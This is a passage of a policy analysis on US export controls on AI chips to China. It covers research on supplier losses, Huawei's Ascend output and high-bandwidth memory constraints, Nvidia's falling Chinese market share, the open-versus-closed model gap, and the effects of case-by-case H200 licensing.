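The most detailed study of suppliers is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. It uses share-price data from 2010 to 2022, so most of its cases predate the chip rules. Crosignani and colleagues recorded when BIS put Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two similar lists, and compared those organisations' American suppliers with American exporters of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers were not listed.

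The suppliers cut off the listed customers, as BIS intended. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than they otherwise would have, and formed at least 60 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would resell to a listed company or be listed next. Over the following three years, the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

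| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | down 2.5% |
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Number of employees | down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
| Capital spending | no significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. Multiplying that by 156 suppliers gives the study's widely quoted total of about $130 billion. This figure reflects what investors expected to lose, not lost sales.

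The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites these results as an assessment of "current export controls" in arguing against the MATCH Act. That description is too broad, because the study covers listings of particular customers and was not designed to measure the effects of the 2022 and 2023 limits on AI chips.

Newer work also finds costs beyond the banned sales. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examined American exporters after the United States restricted sales to Russia in 2014. Affected companies exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. The paper also found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

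Nvidia is in a stronger position than most of these suppliers because its manufacturers can't make enough chips to meet demand. It can usually sell the chips it can't send to China to buyers elsewhere, unless it designed them only for China, as it did the H20. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025.

There is also little sign so far that the controls have slowed American innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that a 2024 CSIS study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, found no negative effect across thirty firms. But two years is a short time to detect the effects of lost revenue on research.

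### Suppliers in other countries

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to study four rounds of US controls on the chip trade, excluding the Entity List. For each controlled product, it compares exports to China with exports of the same product to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled products to China.

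The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of roughly 4 to 7 per cent would have had the same effect. The fall for AI chips alone was probably much larger, because customs categories combine advanced chips with ordinary ones. American figures also exclude chips shipped directly to China from factories in Taiwan, whose exports to China also fell.

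By contrast, American exports of chipmaking equipment to China did not change significantly, while those from other countries rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. EU exports rose by 139 per cent and Japanese exports by 65 per cent.

This suggests that Chinese chipmakers turned to suppliers outside the United States, but they may also have been stocking up. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to order early. Buying equipment a year early undermines American policy less than permanently changing suppliers, and the data end too soon to show which happened.

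### How Chinese companies responded

The closest historical comparison with today's licensing is a 2007 US rule that required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

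The importers of controlled products bought 89.5 per cent less of them from the United States and 55.4 per cent less from all countries combined. They also increased research spending by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods.

This is good evidence that controls can encourage research, though patents do not show that anyone made a working substitute. The comparison is also imperfect because BIS did not choose the 18 products at random. One of its criteria was whether Chinese companies could buy them from other countries, so importers of the other 59 may have had more need to develop their own.

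Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the Entity List replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, leaving their total number of suppliers about the same. But Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing reduced companies' revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, though it did not significantly affect their solvency. The two results would be consistent if the new suppliers provided worse goods, or fewer of them.

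### Huawei's output and its limits

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Its newest model, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations. In TPP:

Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

The Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the end of the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

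Memory is the main obstacle, because China makes very little of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
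| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16 per cent of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and even that figure may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

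Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by using slower memory in half its chips. The 950PR has more than three times the TPP of an H20 but only 40 per cent of the memory bandwidth. It suits the first stage of inference, when a model processes a user's text, better than the second, when the model writes its answer.

The processors themselves are less scarce. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. In its baseline forecast, Ascend production would need at most 20,000 of these. But SMIC's processors are much weaker, because its best process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. US and allied controls on chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason.

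Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips to improve quickly too. It splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could produce with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
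| Combined | about 197 times | 99 times |

On this forecast, Huawei would still make only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, or 3.2 per cent as measured by memory bandwidth. Smuggling in ten times its expected domestic supply of memory would cost over $40 billion and bring Huawei to only 11 per cent.

Huawei also links more chips together, with 8,192 in its next system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. On paper, that system has the computing power of about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks. Linking chips may help Huawei use them more efficiently, but it doesn't increase the number Huawei can make.

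Huawei will launch two more chips in 2027, the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Better designs will not remove the memory shortage. The forecasts for 2028 and later are much less certain than those for 2026, because they depend on factories that are still expanding.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

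Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. By 2025 its share had fallen below 60 per cent, and Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, Tom's Hardware reported. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that puts Nvidia at 39 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2026, with Huawei near 50 per cent. The two sets of figures must be based on different measures of the market, but both show a steep fall in Nvidia's share.

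The projected 8 per cent share for Nvidia in 2026 now looks too low. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If that were half the market, an 8 per cent share would be worth $1.9 billion for the year, less than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter. Nvidia has since stopped shipping those chips, so its share is probably falling again.

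Huawei's market share can grow without China replacing the chips it lost. If Nvidia sold nothing in China and Huawei sold as many chips as before, Huawei's share would rise while China's supply of new chips shrank.

### What would have happened without the controls

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" China's push for self-sufficiency. China would have pursued that goal anyway. Its government was funding domestic chipmakers through a national plan and the Made in China 2025 programme years before the AI chip controls. In 2025 it also discouraged purchases of the H20 chip while the United States was willing to license its export.

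The estimated effect of the controls depends on which ones are assumed absent in the comparison case. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept buying processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found both of these components. Huawei would probably have made more and better chips, though with fewer Chinese parts.

The argument that controls speed up substitution is stronger when they are compared with a policy of restricting equipment and memory but selling Nvidia's chips freely. Under that policy, Chinese companies would have bought fewer Ascends, and Huawei would have had less revenue and fewer developers working with its software. But Huawei would probably have produced about as many chips in 2026, because memory limited its output and Chinese factories could barely keep up with orders.

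The controls may help Huawei most in software. Nvidia improves its CUDA platform partly by learning from the leading AI companies that use it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, could not complete the training and went back to Nvidia. If controls force Chinese developers to keep using CANN, those developers will find its faults and help Huawei fix them.

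The controls have therefore probably increased both China's effort to replace American chips and Huawei's share of the market. There is no good evidence that they have increased China's total supply of computing power, and the memory shortage suggests that they have reduced it.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese AI models are much closer in capability to American ones than one might expect from the chip figures. The evidence comes mainly from comparing the open-weight models that Chinese companies tend to publish with the closed models that the leading American companies sell.

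Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two groups on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results may be more reliable because developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not.

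These gaps are weak evidence about computing power, partly because a single model needs only a small part of a country's chips. A cluster equivalent to 50,000 H100s would take up less than 6 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A country with far fewer chips can still train a few excellent models, but has fewer left for experiments and for serving users. The Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new users after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

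Chinese developers also use chips outside China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training its own model on Fable's answers. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If he is right, Kimi K3 is evidence of what Moonshot could do with American chips and American models, but is little evidence of what Huawei's chips can do.

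The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. The leading American laboratories have stronger models than those they sell, so the true gap may be longer. And the lag is between open and closed models, so it only approximates the gap between China and the United States.

Release schedules may be more informative. Unnamed sources told The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Suppose a company is four months behind on the day it releases a model, and American models keep improving at a steady rate. Just before its next release, it will be:

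4 + 6 = 10 months behind, with a release every six months

4 + 12 = 16 months behind, with a release every year

The gap for China as a whole would widen less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, but the November 2026 rule allows small rentals without a licence and larger ones with BIS approval.

### Three positions on chip sales

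Opponents of selling China any advanced chips argue that it cannot make enough of its own. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, well above Epoch AI's estimate for this year. It found that Huawei would still produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. On this view, every chip Nvidia sells to China adds to a supply that Huawei cannot expand.

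The H200 chips that BIS had approved by May had about as much computing power as everything Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Refusing licences makes most sense if Chinese memory production stays low, if smuggling and overseas rentals do not replace the refused chips, and if the extra computing power would significantly help China's military or its AI companies. The first condition is likely to hold for the next two years, but the second is less certain, given the size of the smuggling cases.

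Since January 2026, BIS has tried to allow sales of older chips under conditions, to keep Chinese developers on American software without giving up the American lead. Adding all the approved H200s to Huawei's output would have doubled China's new supply, but supporters can point out that this would still have been only about 8 per cent of Nvidia's total. Whether that is too much depends on whether the danger comes from China catching up with the United States or from what it can do with a given amount of computing power.

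This position also requires buyers to respect the license conditions and Beijing to let them buy enough chips to stay dependent on US suppliers. BIS has little means of checking whether buyers comply, and so few H200s reached China that they can have done little to keep developers on CUDA.

The case for selling widely rests on revenue and software. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) argues that lower sales would lead American companies to spend less on research and fall behind, but it models a full separation of the American and Chinese chip markets rather than measuring the effects of the present controls. The software argument has better support, because DeepSeek's return to Nvidia suggests that Chinese developers still prefer CUDA when they can get it.

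Wide sales would help American companies most if they had chips to spare and lacked money for research, but neither is true of Nvidia now. Beijing would also have to allow the purchases, which it has often refused to do. The argument for wide sales would become much stronger if demand for AI chips fell elsewhere, or if Huawei solved its memory problem and could take any customer Nvidia gave up.

### The part due to case-by-case licensing

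None of these studies isolates the effect of case-by-case review. The lists that Crosignani and colleagues studied mostly carry a presumption of denial, and Bonnet and colleagues group bans together with licence requirements. The 2007 rule is closer because it depended on what exporters knew about the end use, but it covered a much wider range of goods.

Case-by-case review of the H200 gave China slightly more computing power than the earlier presumption of denial would have. Judging by Nvidia's sales, roughly 80,000 of the chips had reached Chinese buyers by late October, equal to about 9 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for the year. The effect relative to unrestricted sales is harder to judge. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that exporters requested, but Beijing then admitted so few that a higher American limit might have made no difference. If Beijing held back partly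 because buyers had to give BIS their customers' names, the licence terms were partly responsible for the low imports.

The 25 per cent tariff may also have discouraged buyers. Using a price of $30,000 for the H200 and Epoch AI's assumption of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, each $1,000 buys:

| Chip | TPP per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| H200 without the tariff | 528 |
| H200 with the tariff | 422 |
| Ascend 950DT | 400 |

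If buyers paid the whole tariff, it would remove most of the H200's price advantage. Ascends may be cheaper still, since $12 billion in revenue from 1.5 million chips works out to $8,000 each. But the H200 has better software, and Huawei cannot fill every order.

Most of the US–China gap in computing power comes from controls stricter than case-by-case licensing. The presumption of denial keeps the B300, which has 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200, out of China. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit what Huawei can make instead. Case-by-case licensing of older chips affects how much of the gap imports fill.

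Case-by-case licensing probably has its clearest effect on lawful sales. After the 2007 rule, many American exporters avoided Chinese customers whose military connections they could not rule out, and small and medium-sized companies found such checks especially difficult. Sellers are likely to turn down more lawful sales when they must find out more about their customers and risk more by being wrong, and counts of refused licences do not include these lost sales.
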